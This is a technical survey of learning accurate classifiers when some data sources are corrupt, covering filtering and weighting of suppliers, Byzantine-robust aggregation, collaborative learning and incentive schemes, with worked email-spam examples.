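A learner can train an accurate classifier if fewer than half of its sources are corrupt. The damage from the corrupt sources then shrinks towards zero as each source supplies more data. If the learner pools the data first, some damage remains however much data it collects.

A classifier assigns each input to a category, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Its risk is its expected loss on new data, which equals its error rate if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The learner chooses a classifier from a fixed class, and its excess risk is the risk of the chosen classifier minus that of the best one in the class.

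### PAC learning and uniform convergence

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of successful learning in 1984. A class of models is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any τ and δ above zero, some number of samples is enough to bring the excess risk below τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough for every data distribution. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner must come within one percentage point of the best model at least 95 percent of the time.

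Proofs of PAC learnability often rely on uniform convergence. A class of models has uniform convergence if, with enough data, the average losses of all its models are close to their risks at the same time. A single model's average loss on n samples is usually within about 1/√n of its risk. But a learner picks the model that did best on its data, and if it tries many models, some will do well by luck.

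With high probability over n honest samples, every model's average loss on those samples is within s(n) of its expected loss. For classifiers with two categories, s(n) is about √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. If the learner picks the model with the lowest average loss, its excess risk is at most 2s(n), because the average loss may be too low by s(n) for the chosen model and too high by s(n) for the best one.

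### What an adversary can do to pooled data

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary who supplies each example with probability ε and can put anything in it. To illustrate their argument, suppose two email filtering rules agree on every email except invoices from unknown senders, which one rule labels spam and the other labels legitimate. The honest data follow one of the rules, but the learner doesn't know which.

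Let ε = 0.15, and let 17.6 percent of honest emails be such invoices. Honest examples make up 85 percent of the pool, so honest invoices make up 15 percent of it. The adversary fills its 15 percent with invoices that carry the opposite label. The pool then contains equal numbers of invoices marked "spam" and "legitimate", whichever rule is true. The learner has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 17.6 percent of emails.

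In general, the lower limit on error is ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the corruption rate. Equivalently, Kearns and Li state that a learner needs a corruption rate below τ/(1 + τ) to reach an error of τ. Training a filter to 90 percent accuracy therefore requires a corruption rate below 9.1 percent.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) lets the adversary remove honest invoices as well as add false ones, a model known in robust statistics as strong contamination. If 30 percent of emails are invoices, an adversary that can corrupt 15 percent of the data can relabel half the invoices, so their labels are again evenly split. This raises the lower limit on the classifier's error to 2ε.

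Both limits assume that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. A classifier that flips a coin for each invoice has a better worst case, because it gets half of them wrong under either rule. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the lowest errors that randomized classifiers can guarantee. The table gives the limits for ε = 0.15.

| What the adversary can do to pooled data | Deterministic classifier | Randomized classifier |
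|---|---|---|
| Write a random 15 percent of the examples | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| Read the sample, then replace 15 percent of it | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| The same, but the learner knows how inputs are distributed | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Randomizing helps only when the data contain common inputs like the invoice. Blanc shows that if no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data, a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomized one.

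More data doesn't reduce any of the errors in the table, so pooled learning doesn't meet the PAC definition. This is because the adversary can concentrate its changes where they do the most harm. Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms still work, after some modification, if each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half.

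### What changes when the sources stay separate

Konstantinov and colleagues proved that any hypothesis class with uniform convergence remains PAC-learnable if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt and the learner keeps each source's data separate. The result holds even if the number of sources stays fixed while the batches grow. The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover honest suppliers who handle different kinds of email.

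If the adversary controls a fixed set of sources, the excess risk is at most about

1/√((1 − ε)Nn) + ε/√n

This leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the models. The term 1/√((1 − ε)Nn) is the ordinary sampling error from all the honest data. The corrupt sources add ε/√n, which is ε times the sampling error from a single source.

Suppose three of a buyer's 20 suppliers are hostile and each supplier delivers 10,000 labelled emails. With ε = 0.15, the two terms are 0.0024 and 0.0015, which add up to about 0.004. One honest supplier's data alone would give about 0.01. Konstantinov and colleagues take this as an argument for cooperation, because an honest party with its own data gains by sharing it even if some others are malicious. The buyer has even more reason to use all 20 deliveries, because if it picked one supplier at random, it would have a 15 percent chance of training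 on hostile data.

### The filter

The learner in the theorem removes suspicious sources and trains on the rest. It compares sources by their discrepancy, the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's average loss on one batch and its average loss on the other. A small discrepancy means that swapping one batch for the other would make little difference to training. The method has three steps:

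1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep a source if its discrepancy is below a threshold of about 2s(n) with at least half of the other sources.
3. Pool the data from the sources that remain, and choose the model with the lowest average loss.

The learner doesn't need to know ε. If every source is honest, all of them normally pass, and the learner gets the usual sampling error for Nn samples.

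In the email example, suppose 17 percent of emails are invoices and the honest label for invoices is "spam". On an honest delivery, the rule that calls invoices spam makes no mistakes, and the opposite rule has an average loss of about 0.17. If a hostile supplier reverses the labels on all of its invoices, the losses swap, and its discrepancy with every honest supplier is about 0.17. The threshold for this buyer is 0.077 at 95 percent confidence, plus a term that depends on V. That term is small when the buyer is choosing between only these two rules, so the filter removes the hostile supplier.

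A more careful supplier might reverse only 500 of its 1,700 invoice labels. Its discrepancy with honest suppliers is then about 0.05, so it passes. But even if all three hostile suppliers do this, they raise the correct rule's average loss by only 0.0075 and lower the wrong rule's by the same amount, so the correct rule still has a much lower loss. The change could affect the choice between two models only if their risks were within 0.015 of each other, so the wrong choice would add at most 0.015 to the risk.

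### Why the filter works

The proof has two steps. One shows that the filter keeps every honest source and admits only corrupt sources that do limited harm:

- With high probability, every model's average loss on every honest batch is within s(n) of its risk. Any two honest batches are therefore within 2s(n) of each other. Since honest sources are in the majority, each is close enough to at least half of the others to pass.
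- A corrupt source that passes must also be close to at least half of the others. They can't all be corrupt, so it is within 2s(n) of at least one honest source. Its average losses are therefore within 3s(n) of the true risks, for every model.

With 20 suppliers, each supplier needs to resemble at least ten others. A hostile supplier has at most two hostile allies in this example, so it must resemble at least eight honest suppliers.

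The other step shows that training on the remaining data is safe. The (1 − ε)Nn honest samples together put each model's average loss within s((1 − ε)Nn) of its risk. Corrupt sources make up at most a fraction ε of the remaining data if at least (1 − ε)N honest sources pass, so they add an error of at most 3εs(n). As in ordinary learning, the excess risk is at most twice the total:

2s((1 − ε)Nn) + 6εs(n)

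This guarantee has the same form as the rate above if s(n) is about 1/√n, and it improves automatically for classes whose average losses converge faster.

### Why merging first fails

The adversary in this theorem can change only whole sources, which makes it weaker than the one Bshouty and colleagues studied. Konstantinov and colleagues show that this restriction alone doesn't make learning possible, because hostile sources can still prevent a learner from succeeding if it merges the batches before doing anything else.

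Suppose again that 17 percent of emails are invoices. The 17 honest suppliers deliver about 28,900 invoices, all marked "spam". The three hostile suppliers deliver 30,000 emails, of which 28,900 are invoices marked "legitimate" and the rest are ordinary emails, correctly labelled. The merged data would look the same if the honest label were "legitimate" and the hostile suppliers had written "spam". Any algorithm run on the merged data will therefore choose the wrong rule at least half the time in one of these two cases, and the wrong rule misclassifies 17 percent of emails.

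When the data is kept in separate batches by supplier, the attack is obvious. Each honest supplier has about 1,700 invoices marked "spam", while each hostile one has more than 9,600 marked "legitimate". The rule that labels invoices spam has an average loss of zero on every honest batch and about 0.96 on every hostile one.

The theorem on merged data covers every non-trivial class, meaning one with two models that agree on some input and disagree on another. For any such class, there is a distribution and an adversary for which the excess risk exceeds ε/(8(1 − ε)) with probability above 1/20. For this buyer, this lower bound is 0.022, well below the 0.17 in the example, partly because the theorem also covers very small batches.

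The floor of 0.022 includes its constant, but the earlier figures of 0.004 and 0.01 do not. With constants and logarithms included, the filter's guarantee at 95 percent confidence is 0.049 plus a term that grows with √V. The guarantee for one honest supplier is 0.054 plus a larger term of the same kind. The filter's guarantee is therefore still slightly better, but with five hostile suppliers the single honest supplier's is better. If the models are simple, the filter's guarantee is well below the 0.17 loss that merging can cause, but it would fall below 0.022 only with at least 50,000 emails per supplier.

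### Why more sources are not enough

When each source supplies a fixed number of samples, the learner can't remove all the damage by adding sources. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any non-trivial class, the excess risk can exceed ε/(8n) with probability above 1/20, however many sources there are.

Their construction uses an input so rare that most batches don't contain it. Suppose there are now 2,000 suppliers, 300 of them hostile, and only 7.5 in every million emails are invoices. About 123 honest suppliers have at least one invoice in their batch of 10,000 emails. The adversary copies each of those batches, reverses the label on every invoice, and submits the copies as batches from its own suppliers. It fills its other batches with ordinary emails.

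For every delivery with an invoice marked "spam", there is now another with the same invoice marked "legitimate". The learner can't distinguish the original from the copy, even though it has the boundaries of each delivery. If there are ten times as many suppliers and 15 percent are still hostile, there are ten times as many honest deliveries with an invoice, but the adversary can also make ten times as many copies.

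The floor is tiny when deliveries are large. With ε = 0.15, it is about 0.002 for n = 10 and below 0.000002 for n = 10,000. It also disappears as sources are added if the number of hostile ones stays fixed.

This floor of order ε/n is far below the filter's ε/√n, partly because the floor applies even when some model in the class makes no mistakes. When labels are noisy, the adversary can do more, as the two coins from the discrete problem show. Suppose people disagree about a certain kind of email and call it spam almost exactly half the time. With ε = 0.15, n = 10,000 and very many sources, the adversary can make two worlds look the same even though the probability of "spam" differs by 0.0022 between them. If "spam" is slightly more common in one world and "legitimate" in the other, the wrong prediction raises the error rate on these emails by 0.0022. The dependence on ε/√n is therefore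 unavoidable for noisy labels.

### An adversary that chooses its sources late

The bound is weaker for a flexible-set adversary, which reads all the honest batches before choosing which sources to corrupt. Konstantinov and colleagues use the same algorithm, but the term ε/√n becomes ε^(1/4)/√n. For the buyer with three hostile suppliers, the total rises from about 0.004 to 0.009, only slightly below the 0.01 from one honest supplier. The term grows by a larger factor when ε is small. At ε = 0.0001, ε^(1/4) is 0.1, which is a thousand times ε.

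The rate is weaker because the adversary can choose which suppliers to corrupt. With 20 suppliers, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and the proof has to show that the remaining 17 deliveries are representative whichever set is chosen. For a fixed ε, the number of possible sets grows exponentially with N, which cancels the benefit of having more honest data.

Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof. This is certainly true in part, because the proof uses a generous estimate of the number of sets. A tighter estimate would replace ε^(1/4) with about √(ε log(1/ε)), which is 0.03 at ε = 0.0001.

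### Can a computer run the filter?

The theorem is purely statistical and doesn't account for computation. To find the discrepancy between two batches, the learner must search the whole class for the model whose error rates on the two differ most. For a classifier with two categories, it can do this by reversing all the labels in one batch, merging it with the other, and finding the model with the fewest errors on the merged data. The buyer has 190 pairs of suppliers and may need to repeat this for each pair with the other batch's labels reversed, for up to 380 training runs in total. If training misses the best model, the learner underestimates the discrepancy and may keep a harmful supplier.

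Comparing suppliers can fail for large models, even with unlimited computing power. A neural network may be flexible enough to fit any labels on 20,000 different emails. If so, some setting of its parameters classifies all of one supplier's emails correctly and all of another's incorrectly. The discrepancy between two honest suppliers is then 1, the largest possible value, so the learner can't use it to tell honest suppliers from adversarial ones. The learner could compare suppliers with a simpler class of models, but the guarantee would then cover only models from that class.

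Yin and colleagues (2018) and Alistarh and colleagues (2018) designed gradient-based algorithms for distributed training that avoid the search over models. Konstantinov and colleagues report that these algorithms reach nearly the same rate, with an extra term of 1/n. The algorithms are practical, but their guarantees require conditions, such as a convex loss, that neural networks don't satisfy.

Jain and Orlitsky extend their method for learning distributions to classification. For each model, they consider sets such as "emails that the model classifies as legitimate and the supplier labels as spam". A model's error rate is the total probability of two such sets. If the learner can estimate the probability of every set to within γ, the model with the lowest estimated error has an excess risk of at most 4γ. Their variance filter for distributions can also remove batches that distort these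 estimates.

For classes with a finite VC dimension, this gives an excess risk of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n), but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the revealing set in general. Jain and Orlitsky give a polynomial-time algorithm for one family, classifiers that output "yes" when a single number falls in any of up to k intervals. This family could include a filter that flags emails by length alone, but not one that uses their text.

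The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except for the factor √log(1/ε).

| | Konstantinov and colleagues | Jain and Orlitsky, general | Jain and Orlitsky, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Any class with uniform convergence | Two-category classifiers with finite V | Up to k intervals on a line |
| Excess risk | √(V/((1 − ε)Nn)) + ε√(V/n) for two categories | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) |
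| Corrupt fraction | Below 0.5 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.4 |
| Sources needed | Any number with an honest majority | V/ε² | k√n/ε³ |
| Polynomial time | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The corruption term grows with the complexity of the models, V, in the result by Konstantinov and colleagues but not in the one by Jain and Orlitsky. Konstantinov and colleagues compare batches in pairs, and each comparison has to tolerate the largest chance difference over all models, about √(V/n). With many sources, Jain and Orlitsky's variance filter can instead check how the share of samples falling in each set varies across all the batches. For any one set, this share differs between honest batches by only about 1/√n. For V = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.15, the corruption term is 0.015 with pairwise comparisons and 0.002 with the variance filter.

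A buyer with 20 suppliers could not achieve that accuracy. With constants of 1 and the logarithm of n/ε included, the general method would need about 500 suppliers per unit of V, and the efficient method about 330,000 per interval.

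## Can honest parties cooperate when their data differ?

Honest parties can cooperate even when they see different inputs, as long as they label them by the same rule. If each party can have its own classifier, a few liars raise the amount of data needed only modestly. But no method can guarantee a single accurate classifier for everyone, because a liar may contradict the only honest party that has seen a particular kind of input.

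### One rule, different inputs

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, study N honest parties who share a labelling rule. Their examples are branches of a department store, which sell different items in different places, and hospitals with different kinds of patients. If each party learned alone, the total number of samples would be N times what one party needs. They call this multiple the overhead, and they reduce it to about ln N with a simple procedure:

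1. Draw samples from an even mixture of all the parties' data, and train a classifier whose average error is at most τ/4, where τ is the target error.
2. Test the classifier on a few new samples from each party. Its error must be at most τ/2 for at least half of the parties, or the average would be higher. Give the classifier to every party for which it passes.
3. Repeat with the parties that are left.

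With 20 parties, this takes at most five rounds. The ln N overhead holds when N is at most proportional to the VC dimension V, and in general no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The stores can use separate classifiers, but the hospitals would probably want a common one. To build it, Blum and colleagues train a series of classifiers so that at least 60 percent are accurate for any given hospital, then take a majority vote. This raises the overhead to about ln² N. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced it back to ln N, as did *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018).

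### A dispute that nobody else can settle

In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) allows a fraction ε of the parties to lie and shows that a single liar can make a common classifier impossible.

Suppose 18 of 20 email suppliers see only newsletters. The other two, A and B, see only invoices. A labels every invoice "spam" and B labels every invoice "legitimate". If the true label is "spam", A is honest and B is lying, and if it is "legitimate", the reverse holds. The 20 deliveries look the same either way, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, whichever of A and B is honest gets a classifier that mislabels all of that supplier's email. More data would not help. The same construction works for any class of models that can label two inputs in all four possible ways.

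Konstantinov and colleagues could rely on an honest majority because their honest sources all drew from the same distribution. Here 19 of the 20 suppliers are honest, but 18 of them have no data on invoices. Of the two suppliers that do, only one is honest, so there is no honest majority on invoices. A buyer who needs one model would have to find more honest suppliers of invoices.

The dispute does no harm if the learner gives each party its own classifier. A gets one that labels invoices as spam and B gets one that labels them as legitimate, so whichever of them is honest gets the right one. Qiao's motivating case is speech recognition, where a personal model for each user makes sense, but separate models are less suitable for a buyer who plans to release one product.

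### What separate classifiers cost

Qiao's algorithm also runs in rounds, but step 1 must work even when some parties lie. It looks for a group of at least nine tenths of the remaining parties whose examples one classifier can fit perfectly. That classifier is accurate for at least half of the remaining parties, even if the group includes some liars. Once liars could make up more than a tenth of those left, the algorithm trains a separate classifier for each remaining party.

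A buyer with 20 suppliers, two of them hostile, runs the joint search only once. That search serves at least ten honest suppliers, and the buyer then trains up to ten more classifiers separately.

The total number of samples is at most of order

(V ln(1/τ)/τ)(εN + ln N) + N ln(N/δ)/τ

where δ is the probability of failure. When N is at most proportional to V, the overhead is about εN + ln N. With 1,000 users, ten of them lying, that is about 17 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

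The εN part is unavoidable. Suppose one honest user has unusual data from which the rule must be learned, and each liar imitates that user with a different made-up rule. The learner can't tell which of them is honest, so it has to collect enough data to train an accurate classifier for each.

Computation is a bigger problem. With 20 suppliers there are only 211 groups of 18 or more to check, but with 1,000 users there are more than 10¹³⁹ groups of 900 or more. Qiao conjectures that no efficient algorithm can keep the overhead well below N when the number of liars grows as a power of N. His evidence is that a special case of finding a consistent group is finding a large set of mutually connected points in a network, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

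For a buyer with few suppliers, the more serious obstacle is the requirement that some model in the class label every honest example correctly. One mistake by an honest labeller could make honest deliveries inconsistent with each other.

### Combining gradients from untrusted machines

In Byzantine learning, as in the distributed training that Liu and colleagues studied, the parties keep their data and send gradients to a central server. The server usually averages the gradients, but a single Byzantine party can move the average to any value.

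A robust server can instead take the median or the trimmed mean of each parameter's values. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. The example below has four honest machines and one Byzantine machine, and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest machine 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Honest machine 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Honest machine 3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
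| Honest machine 4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Byzantine machine | −50 | 40 |
| Average of all five | −9.16 | 9.56 |
| Median | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 2.03 |
| Average of the honest four | 1.05 | 1.95 |

Yin and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), prove that training with the trimmed mean has an error of order ε/√n + 1/√(nN), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order. The median needs weaker assumptions but adds a term of order 1/n, because the median of skewed averages differs slightly from their mean. With ε = 0.1, n = 10,000 and N = 20, the three terms are 0.001, 0.0022 and 0.0001, so the extra term hardly matters. With n = 10, it would be larger than ε/√n. Alistarh and colleagues also reach the best possible order, for convex losses.

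These rates treat the number of parameters, d, as fixed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that both methods can be worse than the optimum by a factor of √d if the only assumption is that honest gradients have limited variance in every direction. For a model with 10,000 parameters, that factor is 100.

### How much do honest differences limit cooperation?

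*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) removes the trusted server and lets honest parties have different data. It proves that learning in this setting is equivalent to a simpler problem called averaging agreement. Each party starts with a vector, and the honest parties must exchange messages to reach nearly identical vectors. The average of these final vectors must be within C times K of the average of the honest starting vectors, where C is a constant and K is the largest distance between any two honest starting vectors.

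In training, the vectors are gradients, and K measures how much the honest parties' gradients differ for the same model. The gradient of the average honest loss is guaranteed to end up no larger than about CK.

C can't be below ε/(1 − ε), even if every message arrives on time. Suppose 18 machines send 0 and two send 1. If the two that send 1 are Byzantine, the honest machines all agree, K is 0, and the only acceptable answer is 0. But the Byzantine machines might instead be two of the 18 that send 0. The honest average is then 2/18, or 0.11, so answering 0 gives an error of 0.11K. This example doesn't depend on how machines communicate, so a buyer who holds all the data faces the same problem.

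In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) make a related argument about methods that reject updates too far from some reference. To learn from other parties, a method must accept updates that differ from what it already has, and an attacker can use the same allowance. The alternative is to test how each update affects the model's performance, but a party can judge this accurately only if it already has good data, in which case it gains little from cooperating.

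More data may not remove the damage either. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) studies the generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Without attackers, the paper's bound on this error falls in proportion to 1/(nN). With attackers, the bound gains a term that does not depend on n and that grows with the differences between honest parties.

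In one experiment, ten parties, two of them Byzantine, held images of handwritten digits that were divided very unevenly among them. A party that trained alone had a much larger generalization error than the parties that cooperated using robust aggregation. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend cooperation when honest parties' data differ a lot and each party has little data, but consider cooperation unnecessary when all honest parties have the same distribution.

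That advice seems to conflict with Konstantinov and colleagues, who found that cooperation benefits identical honest sources. The results differ mainly because, in the algorithm that Ye and colleagues analyse, each party computes every update from a single random sample, so an attacker can hide a hostile update in the noise of one sample. Averaging over a whole batch first leaves the attacker much less noise to exploit. The result from Ye and colleagues is also only an upper limit on the error, and it assumes a strongly convex loss. They leave general non-convex losses, which include those of most neural networks, as an open problem.

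### What can a buyer use?

Much of the theory of decentralized learning deals with problems that a buyer doesn't have. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that more than two thirds of the machines must be honest, because honest machines can't tell a slow machine from a hostile one that stays silent. If messages arrive on time, an honest majority is enough. With 20 machines, this raises the number of hostile machines that can be tolerated from six to nine. Their more resilient algorithm slowed training by slightly more than a factor of ten, largely because of extra messages. A buyer with all 20 deliveries on its own disks avoids both the stricter limit and the extra messages.

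The buyer can still use robust aggregation by computing a gradient from each delivery and taking the median or trimmed mean of these gradients. A hostile supplier then has less power than a Byzantine machine, since it can influence the gradients only through the data it delivered. The buyer can also inspect the data directly. Raynal and Troncoso leave such checks out of their analysis because the parties they study keep their data private.

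Specialist suppliers are a problem for this approach. Suppose only one of 20 suppliers delivers legal contracts, and some of the model's parameters matter only for contracts. The other 19 suppliers' gradients are zero for those parameters, so the median is zero too and the model never learns from the contracts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that filtering outliers may discard minorities, and a buyer may have paid extra for this kind of data. The buyer would do better to compare suppliers of contracts with one another, which requires having several.

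### Suppliers with a reason to distort

Some suppliers may be dishonest without being set on sabotage. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) consider firms that train a model together but compete for the same customers. Each firm reports the average of its own data, and all receive the average of the reports. A firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own, so when λ is large, the firm cares mostly about its own accuracy.

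Without penalties, cooperation breaks down. As long as a firm gives any weight to its rivals' reports, those rivals gain by distorting them further. The game has no equilibrium in which every firm's distortion is finite.

Under the proposed remedy, each firm pays a constant C times the squared distance between its report and the average report, and the other firms share the money equally. Suppose four firms report 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 6.0, and C is $1,000. The average is 5.25. On net, the firm that reported 6.0 pays $493, and the others receive $173, $227 and $93, respectively.

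If one of 20 firms shifts its report by an amount *a*, its rivals' squared error rises by *a*²/400 and its own net penalty rises by 0.9*Ca*². Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if *C* is above 1/360, measured in the same units as the reward. When everyone is honest, the expected net payment is zero, and firms prefer joining to working alone if λ is above about 0.055.

Collusion weakens the scheme. By the same calculation, if two of the 20 firms shift their reports together and correct their own estimates for the shift, C has to be above 1/80 to deter them, which is 4.5 times the threshold for one firm acting alone. The penalty may also fail to deter a saboteur who values the damage more than the money.

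When money can't be used, the server can add noise to the answer it sends back to a firm with a suspicious report. This works only if every firm gives the server's answer at least some weight, since a firm that ignored it could distort its report without limit and not be hurt by the noise. Dorner and colleagues left this condition out of earlier versions of their theorem and found the error while trying to formalize the paper in Lean, a proof-checking language, with the help of a language model.

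Experiments also tested penalties on neural networks trained on handwriting and tweets, with some participants adding random noise to their gradients. Once the penalty was large enough, participants earned the best reward by adding almost no noise. The experiments did not include firms that push the model in a chosen direction.

Data vendors usually don't receive the buyer's model, so their motives may differ. A vendor might label carelessly to save money, or might compete with the buyer. Payments based on agreement can address carelessness. Dorner and colleagues cite a scheme by Cai and colleagues (2015) that pays crowdworkers more when a model trained on other workers' data predicts their labels well. But they cite evidence that people sometimes settle on dishonest strategies even when honesty is an equilibrium. Payments based on agreement also penalize a vendor whose honest data are unusual,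 so a buyer of specialist data would have to compare each vendor only with others supplying the same kind of data.

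## How can bad sources be found and removed?

A buyer can look for bad sources by comparing each supplier's data with trusted data or with other suppliers' data, or by testing how the model changes when one supplier's data are left out. These checks catch sources that would badly damage the model's average performance, but they can also reject honest suppliers whose data are unusual. The simplest checks also let an adversary do more damage when the model has many parameters.

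The 2019 and 2021 experiments below used linear classifiers and small datasets, so they are weak evidence of how these methods would work for a language model.

### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the learner has a small reference set that it trusts. Their method computes dᵢ, the discrepancy (the largest gap in any model's average loss) between source i and the reference set. It then chooses weights wᵢ, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, to minimize

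Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of samples from source i. Finally, it trains a model on the weighted average of the sources' losses.

The sum Σ wᵢdᵢ is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The square root is smallest when the weights are proportional to the amount of data from each source. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two.

If every source supplies n samples, the best weights are zero for sources with a discrepancy above some cutoff and, for each of the others, proportional to how far its discrepancy is below the cutoff. The cutoff rises with λ/√n. Suppose 17 of a buyer's 20 suppliers have a discrepancy of 0.05, the other three have a discrepancy of 0.20, and n = 10,000.

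| λ | Weight of each of the 17 | Weight of each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.9% | 0 |
| 100 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Very large | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The objective comes from an upper bound on the model's risk. At 95 percent confidence, the constants in that bound give λ = 4.4 if losses are at most 1. This value is very strict, because a supplier with a discrepancy 0.011 higher than that of the 17 would get no weight. In their experiments, Konstantinov and Lampert instead chose λ by cross-validation on the reference set.

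The method doesn't need an honest majority because it relies on the reference set instead. But the theorem assumes that each source's samples are drawn independently from some distribution, so it doesn't cover a coordinated attack.

One set of experiments had no attacker, only honest sources of varying relevance. The experiments classified reviews of an Amazon book as positive or negative, using 100 trusted reviews of that book and 100 reviews of each of ten other products. As the researchers replaced books among those ten products with items such as USB drives, pooling got worse, while the weighting method's error approached that of training on the trusted reviews alone. In a test with all 957 products, the weighting method averaged 28.9 percent error, compared with 30.1 percent for the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent for pooling.

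Another set of tests used 59 sources and a reference dataset, each with 500 animal images. The researchers corrupted some or all of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. They trained models to predict 85 attributes, such as whether an animal is black, which gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupt sources. With 30 corrupt sources, weighting was clearly better than pooling in 370 comparisons and about equal in the other 140. With all 59 corrupt, weighting did about as well as training on the reference dataset alone in every comparison. None of the corruptions was designed to keep a source's discrepancy low, so the tests are better evidence of protection against faulty data than against a careful adversary.

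### Comparing sources with one another

Without a reference set, a learner can compare sources in pairs, as in the discrepancy filter for classifiers. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, extend this idea to classifiers that must be fair as well as accurate. Their measure of fairness is demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give positive decisions, such as approving a loan, at the same rate in each group of people. FLEA adds up three distances between each pair of sources:

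- **Discrepancy** is measured as before, with error rates as the losses.
- **Disparity** is the largest difference in a classifier's unfairness between them, where unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions.
- **Disbalance** is the difference in the share of samples that come from a protected group. If women make up 50 percent of one supplier's samples and 35 percent of another's, it is 0.15.

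For 20 suppliers, the default settings work as follows:

1. Compute the total distance between every pair of suppliers.
2. Score each supplier by the 11th smallest of its 20 distances, counting its distance of zero to itself.
3. Keep the 11 suppliers with the lowest scores, pool their data and train.

As in the earlier filter, a supplier has to resemble at least ten others. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupt and n is large enough, every classifier's error and unfairness can be estimated from the remaining data to within about 1/√n, plus a term proportional to η. Up to a constant factor, this is no better than the accuracy from one honest supplier's data, so the theorem doesn't show that cooperation helps. The theorem also requires η to be less than one eighteenth of the smaller group's share of the population. If that share is 30 percent, η must be below about 0.017.

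Iofinova and colleagues tested a control with no attack and ten attacks, including flipping labels, changing people's recorded group and planting mislabelled examples near real ones. The table shows the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness across all eleven cases, in percent. Fairness is 100 minus the gap in positive decisions. Adult is a standard dataset with 48,841 examples, which they split at random into five sources. In the other rows, each source is census data from one of 51 US states or equivalent areas.

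| Data | Corrupt sources | Pooling | Majority vote | FLEA | Clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 5 | 66.2 / 77.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 70.2 / 97.9 | 70.3 / 98.2 |
| States | 10 of 51 | 73.7 / 87.0 | 74.3 / 93.8 | 75.4 / 99.5 | 75.2 / 99.6 |
| States | 20 of 51 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 71.9 / 81.7 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 75.3 / 99.7 |
| States | 25 of 51 | 58.2 / 73.9 | 65.8 / 60.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

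FLEA nearly matched a learner given a list of the clean sources until almost half the sources were corrupt. At that point, Iofinova and colleagues suggest, sampling error and real differences between the states made it hard to choose the right 26 sources. The earlier discrepancy filter had almost no effect in these tests because its theoretical thresholds are very cautious.

### Leaving one source out

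A more direct test is to train the model without a source and see whether it improves. An older defence, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), tests selected training samples this way, but it can require retraining the model many times. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses records of where data came from and how they were transformed to test all the data from one origin together. If the model does better on evaluation data without that group, the group is discarded.

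Leaving out each supplier in turn takes 21 training runs for 20 suppliers, including one run on all the data. The pairwise discrepancy filter could take 380 runs.

The test can fail when several suppliers collude. Suppose again that each honest supplier delivers 10,000 emails, including 1,700 invoices correctly marked "spam", and each hostile supplier delivers 10,000 invoices marked "legitimate". The model uses whichever label is more common for invoices. With three hostile suppliers, the data contains 30,000 false labels and 28,900 true ones, so the model mislabels invoices. Removing any one hostile supplier leaves only 20,000 false labels and corrects the model.

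With four hostile suppliers, there are 40,000 false labels and 27,200 true ones. Removing one of these suppliers leaves 30,000 false labels, still more than the true ones, so the model is just as wrong as before and all four suppliers pass the test. Leaving out two at a time would reveal them, but testing every pair takes another 190 training runs.

The records of origin must also be reliable, and Baracaldo and colleagues rely on tamper-resistant provenance systems. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes cryptographic methods for protecting the integrity of training data. A buyer could use such methods to verify that a delivery came unaltered from a particular vendor, but not that the vendor was honest.

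### One vote per source

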